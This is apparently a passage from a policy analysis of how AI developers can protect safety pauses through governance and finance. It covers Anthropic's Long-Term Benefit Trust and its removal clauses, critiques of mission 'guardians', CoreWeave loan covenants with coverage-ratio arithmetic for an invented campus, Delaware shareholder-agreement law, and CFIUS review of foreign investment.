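The bottom row contains most safety-relevant decisions, and neither the Trust nor the founders make them as shareholders. The Trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive or stop a release, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It has to choose directors who will, or replace those who will not. This takes longer than a decision by OpenAI's safety committee and is harder to do quietly. But directors who know that independent trustees can remove them may be less inclined to defer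 to the chief executive.

The Trust also keeps its majority only if it fills its seats. If two of its four directors resigned at once, the three elected by general vote would outnumber the remaining two until the Trust replaced them. A developer copying this design should require at least half of the directors present at any meeting to come from the mission body.

Because one holder, the Trust, elects most of Anthropic's board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which does not need a fully independent committee to nominate directors. KSL reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. Anthropic also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

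Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's leaders will accept commercial costs. The Straits Times reports that the company limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and chose not to develop image and video generators. Forgoing the generators also left more computing power for its main products, so that choice may have cost less than it seems. Neither case shows the Trust overruling management.

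### When the founders leave

A founder who quits, dies or sells too many shares can lose their place in Founder LLC. The other members can also remove someone for "cause". Class F starts to end once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row. Anthropic then waits another 450 days, making about 18 months in total, and takes the share back without paying for it. Before the number of founders falls below three, there could be a period with only three members, when two people would control 50.1% of the votes.

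This may not happen for a long time. The Straits Times' account of an early copy of the filing includes the founders' successors as well as the founders, and thezvi expects the founders to run the company more or less indefinitely.

When Class F ends, investors gain the general votes but not control of the board, because the Trust still elects four directors. The board also splits into three groups with three-year terms, and shareholders elect one group each year. Investors who disliked a pause would probably need more than one annual meeting to replace the three directors they choose, and those directors would still be a minority.

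The Trust would then matter more, because founders would not hold a majority of votes to protect it from investors. Whether it could survive a dispute would depend on how shareholders can change or remove it.

### How shareholders can remove the Trust

Anthropic's charter has included what the company calls "failsafe" provisions, which let a large majority of shareholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. In 2023 Anthropic explained that the Trust was an experiment and might need correcting, and said the required majority would grow as the Trust gained power.

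Press reports before the listing put the threshold at 85%, but this rule may not have survived. thezvi reads the October filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. Anthropic's Class E shares give employees other than the founders a vote on a few matters, possibly including changes to the Trust.

The difference matters a great deal, as does the question of which votes count.

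| Possible rule | Who has to agree |
|---|---|
| 85% of general votes, including Class F | The founders and holders of about 70% of Class A |
| 85% of Class A votes only | Holders of 85% of Class A, so the founders' own 23% can block it |
| Founders and employees voting together | The founders and enough of the staff, with no need for outside investors |

In the first row, the founders supply 50.1 percentage points. The other 34.9 must come from Class A, which holds 49.9, so the founders need 70% of that class's votes. Their personal shares would provide a third of the 34.9 points, and they would need about 61% of the remaining Class A votes.

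Under all three rules, investors cannot remove the Trust if the founders all oppose its removal, so the Trust is well protected from investors. But if the founders and the Trust disagreed about a release, the founders could look for allies to abolish the Trust, and under the third rule they would find them among their own employees. Employees who own shares may dislike a costly pause as much as outside investors do.

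The second rule would also weaken over time. The founders have pledged to give 80% of their Anthropic equity to charitable causes. If they gave the full 80% as shares, their part of Class A would drop from about 23% to under 5%, too little to block a change alone. The charities would hold the donated shares and might not vote the same way.

Anthropic had to attach its charter to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document for its share sale. Later versions replaced parts of that filing, so anyone judging the company needs to read the removal clause in the charter now in force. The clause should state the voting threshold, which classes vote, whether Class F counts at its full weight, and whether the board must approve the vote first.

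### The case against self-appointed guardians

Fried and Reiter think that a mission body can be dangerous as well as weak. They study what they call guardians, people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. Their main example is an ice cream company. They argue that guardians are accountable to no one, and that a company cannot reward them for success because no one can measure "benefit to humanity" the way they can measure profit. Guardians may therefore harm investors and also defeat their own purpose, a combination Fried and Reiter call "double trouble."

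Unilever, a consumer goods group, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000. To complete the deal, it agreed to leave Ben & Jerry's with a board of eleven members, nine of whom chose their own successors. The board had the main responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive.

The arrangement lasted about twenty years without an open dispute. The board said in a later lawsuit that it had persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, that the local economy depended on.

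In July 2021 the board of Ben & Jerry's decided that the company should stop selling ice cream in Israeli-controlled territories beyond the country's 1967 borders. The company told its Israeli licensee that it would not renew his licence. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, also promised that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel by other means, against the board's wishes. Boycotts of both companies and several lawsuits followed, and some US states sold Unilever securities. Fried and Reiter say that Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything he needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories, so the board's decision led to the opposite of what it wanted.

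Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023. The directors put investors' money at risk, Altman returned in a stronger position, and several of the researchers most concerned with safety eventually left to start possible competitors.

Given this history, Fried and Reiter see Anthropic's removal clause as a strength. If the trustees began to act destructively, a large majority of investors could dismiss them before the damage spread. That should make investors more willing to buy shares, and a company that can raise money on acceptable terms is more likely to keep a mission body at all. Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will choose guardians whom investors cannot remove. They also acknowledge a drawback, since trustees who can lose their jobs are more likely to do too little.

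Fried and Reiter's paper dates from May 2026, before Anthropic gave its founders a majority of the general votes. Under each rule in the table above, investors now either need the founders' help to remove the Trust or have no part in removing it. The clause therefore protects investors less than Fried and Reiter thought.

The evidence behind their argument is also thin. They know of only three companies with guardians of this kind, and two of those had a crisis. They exclude companies controlled by a trust or foundation, such as Hershey and Novo Nordisk, because those bodies' aims mostly match investors' interests. That is reasonable for their question, but it leaves very few cases to generalise from. Fried has also served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

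The Ben & Jerry's case may be better evidence about divided power than about guardians. The board could make a public commitment but could not force the staff to carry it out, because Unilever chose the chief executive. A board that controlled both might have achieved its aim, however much that harmed Unilever. Anthropic's Trust is better placed in this respect, because the directors it elects can appoint and dismiss the chief executive. The Ben & Jerry's board had also taken up a subject that its founding documents did not clearly cover. Fried and Reiter note that the company's historical mission concerned subjects like sustainability and farming, and that its articles called the mission "nonpartisan".

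### The case that guardians are too weak

Most critics worry that moving investors' votes to a mission body does too little to limit commercial pressure. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard wrote in *Harvard Business Review* in 2023 that, even with creative governance, it would be hard to restrain the profit motive in companies that need so much cash. The legal scholar Gad Weiss, in the 2025 working paper *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, identifies three sources of pressure, which Fried and Reiter summarise. Venture investors pay in stages and can hold back the next payment. Technology companies can use their influence over a startup to advance their own interests. A founder whom the company cannot do without can refuse to put safety first. None of these pressures depends on votes, so moving votes to a mission body does not remove them.

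*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raises a similar doubt about the removal clause. It argues that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had neither published the details nor shown that the Trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman later obtained the charter from the state of Delaware. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reports that the only fairly important new information was the size of the majorities needed to change the Trust, and that the earlier concerns remained.

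A high threshold answers part of this objection. Before the listing, an 85% rule would have let any group with more than 15% of the relevant votes protect the Trust. The founders' holdings now make removal by investors alone very unlikely. But the Trust's power matters only if the trustees are willing to use it, and a high threshold does not ensure that they are. Trustees who expect the founders and staff to unite against them might never replace a director over a safety dispute. Outsiders could not tell whether trustees who always sided with management agreed with it or were afraid to disagree.

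Fried and Reiter's warning and the critics' doubts can both be right, because a mission body whose mildest power is to replace people may do nothing for years and then act too drastically. OpenAI's 2023 board had wide legal power, but it is best known for using that power to dismiss the CEO, a decision it could not sustain.

Fried and Reiter also doubt that guardians at one or two companies would help the public much, because rivals could release whatever the guarded company held back. This objection applies to any developer that acts alone, whoever holds its votes. It is weaker when the danger comes from the company's own model, for example because someone could steal it.

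### Choosing an arrangement

The table shows how each design would probably handle four disputes if the founder in the first column has a majority of the votes and no contract gives investors a veto.

| Dispute | One founder | Foundation, as at OpenAI | Trust and founders, as at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors want to end a pause | The founder can refuse | The directors must ignore investors' returns | The directors can refuse, and investors cannot replace them |
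| The chief executive wants a risky release | Nobody can stop a founder who is also chief executive | The safety committee can block it | Four directors can block it if they are willing |
| Staff threaten to leave over a safety decision | The founder has to persuade them | The board may give way, as in 2023 | The board may give way, and staff may also be able to vote on the Trust |
| The people in charge become careless | No remedy while the founder keeps the votes | The attorneys general may step in | Founders and trustees can each check the other, but only in part |

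If a developer's founders are trustworthy and likely to stay, who holds the votes makes little difference at first. It matters once they leave or change their minds, and by then they may have no reason to accept a new check on their power. A mission body is therefore easiest to create before the first large share sale, when the founders still control the charter and investors can account for the arrangement in the price they pay.

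Combining OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms would probably work better than using either alone. The mission body could elect most of the directors, as the Trust does, and have a direct power to delay a release for a fixed period, say 90 days, while outside experts examine the model. It could then act on a specific risk without a fight over who runs the company. Its members should not own shares in the developer or serve on the company's board.

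The charter should list the safety-relevant decisions that the mission body covers. The Ben & Jerry's dispute arose partly because each side could interpret the company's mission differently. Fixed terms would also help, because a trustee who must leave after six years has less to gain from pleasing management and less time to pursue a private cause. Ben & Jerry's adopted term limits in December 2025, after its board chair had served for seven years.

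One safe removal clause would require separate majorities of the founders, the employees and the outside investors, so that no group could remove the mission body alone. The vote should take effect only after a year, during which the body keeps all its powers. Shareholders could then remove a body that had failed, but could not abolish it to release a model it had just delayed.

The mission body also needs its own lawyers, its own budget and access to the developer's safety staff, or it will know only what management chooses to tell it. The developer, in turn, needs enough cash to get through a pause or any other decision the body might make. In the hypothetical project, the campus rent is $6bn a year, so a six-month pause would cost $3bn in rent for that site alone, before wages or lost sales. If the developer holds only $1bn, its mission body will have to choose between ending the pause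 early and asking investors for money on whatever terms they offer.

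## Writing loan covenants and consent rights that leave safety decisions alone

Even if a mission body has the power to order a pause, the pause can put the developer or its landlord in default on a loan. Lenders then gain influence over what happens next, although they own no shares. Their power comes from covenants in the loan agreement, and shareholders can get similar power from consent rights. The same documents can also limit the power of lenders and investors, and a developer has the best chance of negotiating those limits before it needs the money.

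### The covenants in a CoreWeave loan

CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents AI chips to customers such as Meta, publicly files its loan agreements with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its *Credit Agreement* (2026), signed in May, lets a CoreWeave subsidiary borrow up to $3.1bn, mainly to buy chips and related equipment. The subsidiary repays the loan with income from two customer contracts. In the invented project, the project company takes the subsidiary's role and the developer is the customer.

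| Type of covenant | CoreWeave's version | How it could matter in a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Financial test | Income after running costs must be at least 1.35 times debt payments. The test is monthly and covers the last three months. | Income falls if the customer pays only for what it uses. |
| Limit on new debt | The subsidiary may borrow very little elsewhere. The general allowance is $25m. | It cannot take out a large emergency loan. |
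| Limit on asset sales | It may sell surplus equipment, but not chip servers. | It cannot raise cash by selling idle machines. |
| Change of control | CoreWeave must keep full ownership of the chain of companies down to the borrower. | It cannot bring a new part-owner into the subsidiary to raise cash. |
| Material adverse change | Several clauses apply only if an event would seriously harm the subsidiary's business, finances or ability to pay. | Lenders may argue that a long pause does so. |
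| Cross-default | A default on more than $35m of the subsidiary's other debt counts if it makes that debt due early. | One missed test can spread to other loans. |
| Step-in rights | The subsidiary must try to get letters that let lenders take its place in certain data-centre leases. | Lenders could bring a new operator into the building. |

A safety pause is most likely to trigger the clause on customer contracts, which puts the loan in default if either contract is "suspended or enjoined" for any reason, unless the subsidiary replaces it within 90 days with a similar contract from a comparable customer. A court order that halts the work would count. The clause does not cover what happens if the suspension ends, although lenders can use their remedies only while a default continues.

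The subsidiary also needs its lenders' consent before it agrees to a suspension that would seriously harm its business, so CoreWeave and a customer could agree that a pause was sensible and still need the lenders' permission.

A customer that stops training but keeps paying has not necessarily suspended its contract. The invented project's lease should define suspension to exclude leaving the machines idle or using them for something else.

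CoreWeave's definition of an adverse change covers the subsidiary's business, operations, assets and finances but omits "prospects", a word lenders often ask for. A developer should resist that word in its own loans, because holding back a model mostly reduces future earnings.

Some companies' loan agreements also count the replacement of most directors as a change of control. A developer with a mission body should never accept this term. If the body used its power to appoint a new board majority, the developer might have to repay its debts at once, and knowing this could deter the trustees from using that power.

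### What lenders can do after a breach

Lenders must wait before they can act on some breaches. CoreWeave's subsidiary has three business days to make a late interest payment and 30 days to fix many other failures. If it fails the financial test, its parent can put in cash that counts as income, which lenders call an equity cure. Lenders cannot demand early repayment over the failed test during the time allowed for this cure.

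Once a default stands, the lenders can cancel any money they have not yet lent and demand the whole loan back. They can also enforce their claim on the subsidiary's equipment, bank accounts and shares. A charge for early repayment applies even if the lenders forced the repayment. In the first year, the charge roughly equals the present value of the interest they would have earned. It falls to 2% of the loan in the second year and 1% in the third. On the invented project's debt, 2% would be about $540m.

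Lenders often renegotiate instead. TipRanks' *CoreWeave triggered defaults after violating terms of loan, FT says*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that CoreWeave broke several terms of a $7.6bn loan in 2024 and asked Blackstone, its biggest lender, to amend the terms and waive the defaults.

CoreWeave needed more flexibility a year later. In November 2025 it lowered its revenue forecast because a data-centre developer was behind schedule (Fortune, 2025). On 31 December its lenders agreed to change another loan. According to Reuters' *CoreWeave Amends Credit Agreement to Ease Liquidity and Covenant Terms* (2026), they lowered its minimum cash balance to $100m for certain months, postponed the first financial tests and allowed unlimited equity cures until late October 2026.

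Lenders will therefore accept a delay when they expect to be paid afterwards. But CoreWeave had to ask each time. A developer in the middle of a pause would have few alternatives when it asked, and a lender could reasonably want to know when the pause would end before agreeing. The lender could also charge a fee or set a deadline for resuming. A clause agreed in advance removes the lender's power to demand such terms during a pause.

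### How a pause changes the coverage ratio

The debt service coverage ratio is the cash available in a period divided by the interest and principal due in that period. Lenders want it comfortably above 1, so that income can fall without causing a missed payment.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the invented project has a single $28bn loan at 7%, repaid in equal annual amounts over 15 years. Suppose also that the project company, not the developer, pays the site's running costs of $1.2bn a year.

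- Annual debt payment: ($28bn × 0.07) ÷ (1 − 1.07⁻¹⁵) = $3.07bn
- Cash available: $6bn of rent − $1.2bn of running costs = $4.8bn
- Coverage ratio: $4.8bn ÷ $3.07bn = 1.56

The lenders require a ratio of at least 1.25, so the project passes easily. If the developer owes rent whether or not it uses the site, a three-month pause leaves the ratio at 1.56.

If rent depends on use and the whole site stands idle for three months, the year's rent falls to $4.5bn. The project company has $3.3bn left after running costs, and the ratio drops to about 1.07. The company can still make every payment due that year, with more than $200m to spare. But it has breached the covenant, and unless someone cures the breach, the lenders can demand all $28bn. Curing it with new equity would take about $540m.

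The period lenders test matters as much as the ratio they require. The table assumes the site earns no rent during the pause and running costs stay the same.

| Length of pause | Ratio over 12 months | Ratio over 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| One month | 1.40 | 0.91 |
| Three months | 1.07 | 0 |

CoreWeave's loan uses a three-month test period. If rent depends on use, a pause of about two weeks would breach a 1.25 requirement under a three-month test, while a 12-month test would allow a pause of almost two months. A developer that cannot get take-or-pay terms should at least ask for a 12-month test.

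Faster repayment leaves even less room for a pause. In the earlier plan for this campus, the project company pays about $5bn a year to repay $18bn of chip loans over five years and cover interest on another $10bn of debt. Even if the developer paid all the running costs, $6bn of rent would cover those payments only 1.2 times, so the project would fail a 1.25 test even without a pause. The rent would have to rise to about $6.24bn, or the lenders would have to accept a lower ratio. A 15-year loan avoids this problem but lasts far longer than the chips, so lenders would want someone to promise to replace the chips or cover their loss of value.

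### What shareholders can block

Venture-capital funds usually ask for a list of decisions that need their approval. Many US deals start from the National Venture Capital Association's model documents, which give some vetoes to the investors as a class of shareholders and others to a director the investors appoint. The parties negotiate the exact list.

| Decision that investors can often block | How the veto could affect safety |
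|---|---|
| Changing the charter | It could stop the developer from creating or strengthening a mission body. |
| Changing the size of the board | It could keep out additional independent directors. |
| Issuing shares that rank equal to or above theirs | It could stop the developer from raising money during a pause. |
| Borrowing above a set amount | It could do the same, or hold up an urgent security programme. |
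| Hiring, dismissing or paying senior executives | It could protect a chief executive who ignores safety warnings. |
| Leaving a line of business | It might apply when the developer withdraws a dangerous product. |
| Licensing important technology outside the ordinary course of business | It might apply to giving outside evaluators deep access to a model. |

Investors have ordinary reasons for wanting consent rights, such as stopping founders from issuing themselves cheap shares. The developer can leave these rights in place but exempt safety-relevant decisions and, up to a stated amount, the spending and borrowing needed to carry them out. If the exemption didn't cover spending, an investor could allow a security programme in principle and then refuse to approve its budget.

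Most of these rights end when a company lists its shares, so they matter more at private developers than at Anthropic. But a large investor can negotiate a separate contract that continues after the listing.

### What Delaware allows by contract

Delaware's courts and legislature recently disagreed about whether a company could sign a contract requiring its board to get a shareholder's permission before acting. Section 141(a) of the state's corporation law makes the board responsible for managing the company unless the law or the company's charter provides otherwise.

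The main case concerned Moelis & Company, an investment bank. When it listed in 2014, its founder, Ken Moelis, held 96.8% of the votes and had a separate agreement that required the board to get his approval for major decisions, according to InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (2026). A firefighters' pension fund bought shares that November and sued in March 2023. In February 2024 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, ruled that his approval rights violated section 141(a).

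In *Wagner v. BRP Group, Inc* (2024), the same court considered similar approval rights held by an insurance company's founders. It struck down their veto because the veto was part of an agreement about how to govern the company, but added that a version of it "could well be valid in a commercial agreement". A bank's covenant is usually commercial because the bank is protecting a loan.

The legislature reversed the effect of these rulings for new contracts. Section 122(18), which lets a company give shareholders vetoes or promise them not to take certain actions, took effect on 1 August 2024, less than six months after the Moelis ruling (Erlain, 2025, *Validity of Stockholder Agreements with Delaware Corporations*). In return, the company needs to receive only the minimum its own board sets, according to the Delaware law firm Richards, Layton & Finger (2024). If the company breaks the contract,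 the shareholder can use the ordinary legal remedies, which may include damages.

On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis ruling because the pension fund had waited too long to sue. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026) notes that the court did not decide whether the founder's rights were valid. The delay mattered because the court considered the rights "voidable", whereas a "void" act can be challenged at any time. O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026), in *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund*, explain that the test for this distinction was whether the company had any lawful way to achieve the same result, not whether it had chosen the right one.

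In *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis, Holding Claims Regarding Stockholder Agreement Are Time-Barred* (2026), Cooley expects such agreements to become harder to challenge in practice. A developer should therefore assume that any veto over safety decisions it agrees to will stand. Its best defence is still to ban such vetoes in its charter, because the charter overrides any contract made under section 122(18).

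A charter ban may not work as well against a lender, because section 122(18) concerns contracts with shareholders in their capacity as shareholders. So the developer should put the same limit in its loan agreements.

Section 122(18) can also help a mission body that is a shareholder, such as Anthropic's Trust, which holds one share. A company with such a body could promise it by contract never to give investors a veto over safety-relevant decisions. If the company broke that promise, the body could go to court without first replacing any directors.

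### Observers and information rights

A board observer attends board meetings and usually receives the same papers as the directors, but cannot vote. Information rights entitle an investor to documents such as accounts and budgets, and sometimes to question managers. Neither an observer seat nor information rights let an investor block a decision.

Board observers have no vote, but they can still give an investor influence. An investor that hears about a possible delay before the board has decided can lobby directors or prepare to sell. Observers generally do not owe the company the legal duties that directors owe, so only a contract limits what they do with the information. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board from late 2023 until July 2024, while also selling competing AI products.

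| Right | Can it stop a decision? | Main risk to safety | Useful limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent right | Yes | The investor blocks or delays a pause. | Exclude safety-relevant decisions. |
| Board observer | No | The investor lobbies directors before they decide. | Exclude the observer from safety discussions and their papers. |
| Information right | No | The investor learns of security weaknesses or a rival's plans. | Supply financial information only. |

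Observer agreements often let the company exclude the observer from discussions that involve trade secrets, legal advice or a conflict of interest for the investor. A developer should add safety and security to that list, and should not have to explain each exclusion, because the explanation could reveal that the board was considering a pause.

Shareholders need accounts to value their stakes, and lenders need to know the project's income to test its coverage ratio. Both can get this information without being told why a model is late.

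### A clause for safety pauses

The following plain-language terms would protect a pause at the hypothetical campus. The developer, the project company and the lenders would all sign them, because a promise in the lease alone would not bind the lenders.

1. A safety pause is a period in which the developer stops or limits training, or delays, restricts or withdraws a model, because its board or mission body has decided in writing and in good faith that continuing could cause serious harm. A pause to save money or wait for customers does not count.
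2. A safety pause is not a default, an adverse change or a suspension of the lease. It cannot trigger a default under any other agreement between the same parties, and lenders may not withhold money they have agreed to lend because of it. Missing a debt payment is still a default.
3. For each month of a safety pause, the coverage test uses the average monthly rent from the year before the pause.
4. The project company keeps $1.07bn in a reserve account. During a safety pause it may spend the money on debt payments and running costs, and it then has 12 months to refill the account.
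5. These protections last for up to 90 days in any 12 months. The developer can extend them once, by another 90 days, if it pays the site's debt payments and running costs for that period in advance.
6. Lenders may not use a consent right or a remedy to direct training, releases, security or outside evaluation, or to demand technical information about a model.
7. These terms bind anyone who buys the loan or takes over the lease.

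The reserve covers three months of debt payments ($0.77bn) and running costs ($0.3bn). The project company would lose $1.5bn of rent over the same period, so its owners would go without about $0.43bn of income. If the company borrowed the reserve at 7% and earned 4% on it (both rates are invented), holding it would cost about $32m a year.

The third term is necessary even with a full reserve. Suppose the site earns no rent for three months and the lenders test only those months. Even if they counted the reserve as income, it would exactly cover the debt payments and running costs, so the ratio would be 1.0, which is below 1.25.

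The time allowed for refilling the account also matters. CoreWeave's subsidiary must hold enough cash or bank guarantees to cover the next three months' interest and one month's principal. The same requirement would come to about $0.58bn in the invented project's first year. If the reserve falls short, the subsidiary has only 15 business days to top it up. A reserve with that deadline protects lenders but is little use in a long pause. The invented campus normally has about $1.73bn a year left after debt payments, so it could refill its account from income in seven or eight months.

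If rent is due regardless of use, the developer rather than the project company needs the cash. The ratio does not change, but the developer still needs the second and sixth terms. Without them, lenders could treat the pause as an adverse change or ask for powers over it.

When the time limit expires, the ordinary financial tests apply again. The loan may then be in default, and lenders can take the site if nobody pays, but they still cannot make the developer resume training.

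The default clauses, consent rules and financial tests in CoreWeave's loan agreement contain no exception for a safety pause. We can't tell from this one agreement whether other public contracts do, especially since CoreWeave is a cloud company and does not decide when its customers train models. BamSEC, a database of company filings, lists several other CoreWeave loan agreements. A developer's lawyers should search those agreements and other companies' filings for a precedent, because lenders will more readily accept a clause that another bank has already signed.

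The CoreWeave agreement shows that lenders accept related limits. The banks that administer the loan are not liable for delays caused by events beyond their control, such as epidemics and computer failures. The hypothetical developer would ask for a similar list of excused events for itself.

Two other terms in the CoreWeave agreement are worth copying. For certain customer changes, lenders lose their right to object if they do not reply in writing within five business days. The same rule would suit any consent that a developer needs urgently. The borrower can also name companies, including competitors, that may not buy the loan, which could stop a rival from acquiring a lender's rights over the invented campus. However, a competitor's lending fund can still buy the loan unless the borrower has barred it by name, and the bank that administers the loan has no duty to check. The developer should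 close this gap in its own agreement.

### Lenders' objections

Lenders will worry that a developer with too few customers could abuse the clause by announcing a safety pause to stop paying rent. It would help to have a mission body with no economic stake make the decision, and to have an outside evaluator confirm within two weeks that the concern is genuine. If the lenders still suspect bad faith, they can go to arbitration, but the pause should continue while the arbitrator decides. The time limit caps the loss from a false claim. The strongest protection is to keep rent due throughout the pause, because a developer then saves no rent by faking a concern.

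Some of these protections also create safety risks. An evaluator who must approve the pause can also refuse, and a board may hesitate to act on early warning signs that it cannot yet prove. The evaluator should therefore confirm only that the decision was genuine, not that it was correct.

Lenders may also ask for more interest. We can't estimate how much more without a priced example of the clause, but CoreWeave's loans show how strongly lenders react to doubts about who will pay them. The figures below are the margins CoreWeave pays above a standard market rate.

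| Loan in 2026 | Margin | Support |
|---|---|---|
| March, $8.5bn | 2.25 points | Chips and customer contracts with Meta |
| May, $3.1bn | 4.5 points | Chips, two customer contracts and CoreWeave's guarantee |
| August, $2.6bn | 5.5 points | The borrower's assets and CoreWeave's guarantee |

The margins come from The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026), which attributes the low March figure to stronger contractual backing and a different risk structure. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) values the Meta contracts at $19bn or more. Moody's rated the March loan A3, well within investment grade, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on Landmark $8.5B Financing Facility* (2026). The August loan was below investment grade. CoreWeave's own guarantee of the March loan covers only specified "bad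 acts", according to FinancialReports. Lenders therefore charged the lowest margin on the loan that CoreWeave itself guaranteed least, presumably because they trusted Meta to pay.

This suggests that a safety clause would cost little if a strong company owed the rent regardless of use, and much more if the lenders had to bear the lost income. In the invented project, an extra quarter of a percentage point of interest would add about $49m to the annual debt payment. A full point would add about $197m and reduce the coverage ratio from 1.56 to 1.47, still above the required 1.25. Holding the reserve costs $32m, so a developer may find it cheaper to offer a larger reserve than to pay a higher rate.

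Lenders can also object that the chips lose value while they sit idle. If the invented campus's chips last five years, they lose about $1.15bn of their value in three idle months. This is a fair reason to insist that debt payments continue on schedule, as the reserve allows. It is a weaker reason to demand control over the pause, because the chips would lose value just as quickly in use.

The hardest case is a pause that follows a serious accident. Customers may leave and lawsuits may begin while the machines are idle, so the developer may be unable to pay even after the pause ends. No clause can make lenders ignore that risk, and most would refuse to sign one that required them to. The clause can only ensure that lenders act because the developer missed payments, not because it decided to pause.

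## Taking money from foreign governments

A bank or pension fund that finances an AI developer mainly wants a return, and a contract can limit most of what it might do to protect that return. A foreign government may have other aims, such as getting advanced models for its ministries or army, a supply of American chips, or goodwill from the US government. It can also apply pressure in ways that private investors cannot. It decides who may do business in its country, it can offer cheap land and power, and its ministers can complain directly to the developer's own government.

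In the Gulf, investment and access to chips have become closely linked. Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) describes President Trump's May 2025 visit to Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) with many technology executives. On the day he landed, he dropped a Biden-era rule setting detailed limits on chip exports. The White House then said that the UAE had agreed to pay for data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those it builds at home. A state that invests on those terms is partly paying for access to chips, so it may care less about the profit from one American site than about its standing with the US government.

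A government may also come to rely on the models of a developer it has invested in. If its hospitals or police use a model, the government has a reason to resist the developer withdrawing it, even if that would not affect the value of its shares.

### How the US reviews a foreign stake

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of government departments, chaired by the Treasury, that reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. It once dealt mainly with takeovers, but a 2020 Federal Register rule, *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons*, extended the committee's powers to some stakes that don't give the investor control.

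A review proceeds roughly as follows:

1. The parties check whether the investor would gain control. CFIUS can review a foreign investor's control of any US business.
2. If it would not, they check whether the business is a sensitive one. A business is sensitive if it develops critical technology, runs certain infrastructure or holds sensitive personal data about US citizens.
3. If it is, they check whether the investor gets any of the rights that make a small stake reviewable.
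4. They work out whether they must file or may choose to.
5. CFIUS clears the deal, sets conditions or asks the President to block it.

US regulations set no minimum shareholding for control. In one example in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, a foreign company buys 9% of a US company and controls it because it gains vetoes over important matters, including the dismissal of senior executives. In another example, a foreign company buys 13%, appoints one of seven directors and receives only standard protections for minority shareholders, so it does not control the company. Those protections include vetoes over selling the whole business, filing for bankruptcy and changing the rights of the investor's own shares. A developer can safely offer these standard vetoes to a state fund.

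A large AI developer is probably a sensitive business even if its models are not critical technology, because it may hold personal data on millions of users. Whether the models are critical technology is less clear since Trump dropped the Biden rule, which would also have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. A company that owns only a data centre is harder to classify.

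In a sensitive business, a stake of any size is reviewable if it gives the investor one of three things, according to FindLaw's *Covered investment*:

- access to important technical information that is not public
- a board seat, an observer's seat or the right to nominate a director
- any part, other than by voting shares, in substantive decisions about critical technology, sensitive personal data or critical infrastructure

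A 0.5% stake with an observer's seat is therefore open to review, while a 5% stake with none of these rights normally is not. An investor without these rights can still receive the company's accounts, because financial results do not count as technical information. To avoid review, an investor with up to 10% of the votes must also intend to stay passive. A fund that bought 7% and then campaigned to replace the chief executive could no longer claim that intention.

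These conditions are close to what a developer needs for safety, since decisions about critical technology include whether to develop and release it. But they do not cover influence through votes, and they do not usually apply to loans. CFIUS will normally consider a foreign loan only when a default, or the threat of one, could give the lender control or one of the three rights. A state fund could therefore lend, without any review, on terms that discourage the developer from pausing. The developer has to rule out such terms in the loan agreement.

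### When a state-backed buyer must file

Parties to a deal can usually choose whether to file with CFIUS, which can review an unfiled deal even after it closes. But eCFR's *Mandatory declarations* requires a filing when a foreign investor acquires a "substantial interest" in a sensitive US business (at least 25% of the votes) and a single foreign state has a substantial interest in the investor (at least 49%). This rule exempts a few close allies, currently Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

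Filing is also compulsory for many investments in a business whose critical technology would need a US licence for export to the investor or one of its large owners. This second rule has no minimum stake. Its text is more reliable than the first official example, which still includes an industry test that the rule no longer contains.

In the hypothetical $40bn project, the sovereign fund holds $3.2bn of the equity and 31% of the votes. If the project company were a sensitive business, the fund would have to file. It could avoid the 25% rule by taking slightly more than $0.8bn of its stake in non-voting shares, which would bring its share of the votes to just under 25%.

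The parties must file at least 30 days before closing. They can submit a short declaration, which CFIUS assesses within 30 days, or a full notice, which can take 90 days or more. The penalty for failing to make a compulsory filing can be up to $5m or the value of the deal, whichever is greater.

A state can also invest through a fund that an American firm manages. Neither compulsory rule applies to such a fund if the manager has sole charge and the foreign investors cannot control its decisions or dismiss the manager. They must also have no access to technical information through a seat on an advisory committee, according to the eCFR. In one official example, the fund does not have to file, but a foreign investor in it does because the company gave it technical information. A single briefing that discloses such information could therefore make a passive investment illegal.

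### Faster reviews for allied investors

In a February 2025 memorandum, Trump called for tougher reviews of Chinese money and easier ones for allies. He asked the Treasury for a fast track for investors from allied and partner countries, explicitly including sovereign wealth funds, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In return, these investors would have to avoid partnering with US adversaries. Trump also welcomed passive investment from every country and asked for deal conditions that companies can complete by a set date instead of having to follow them indefinitely.

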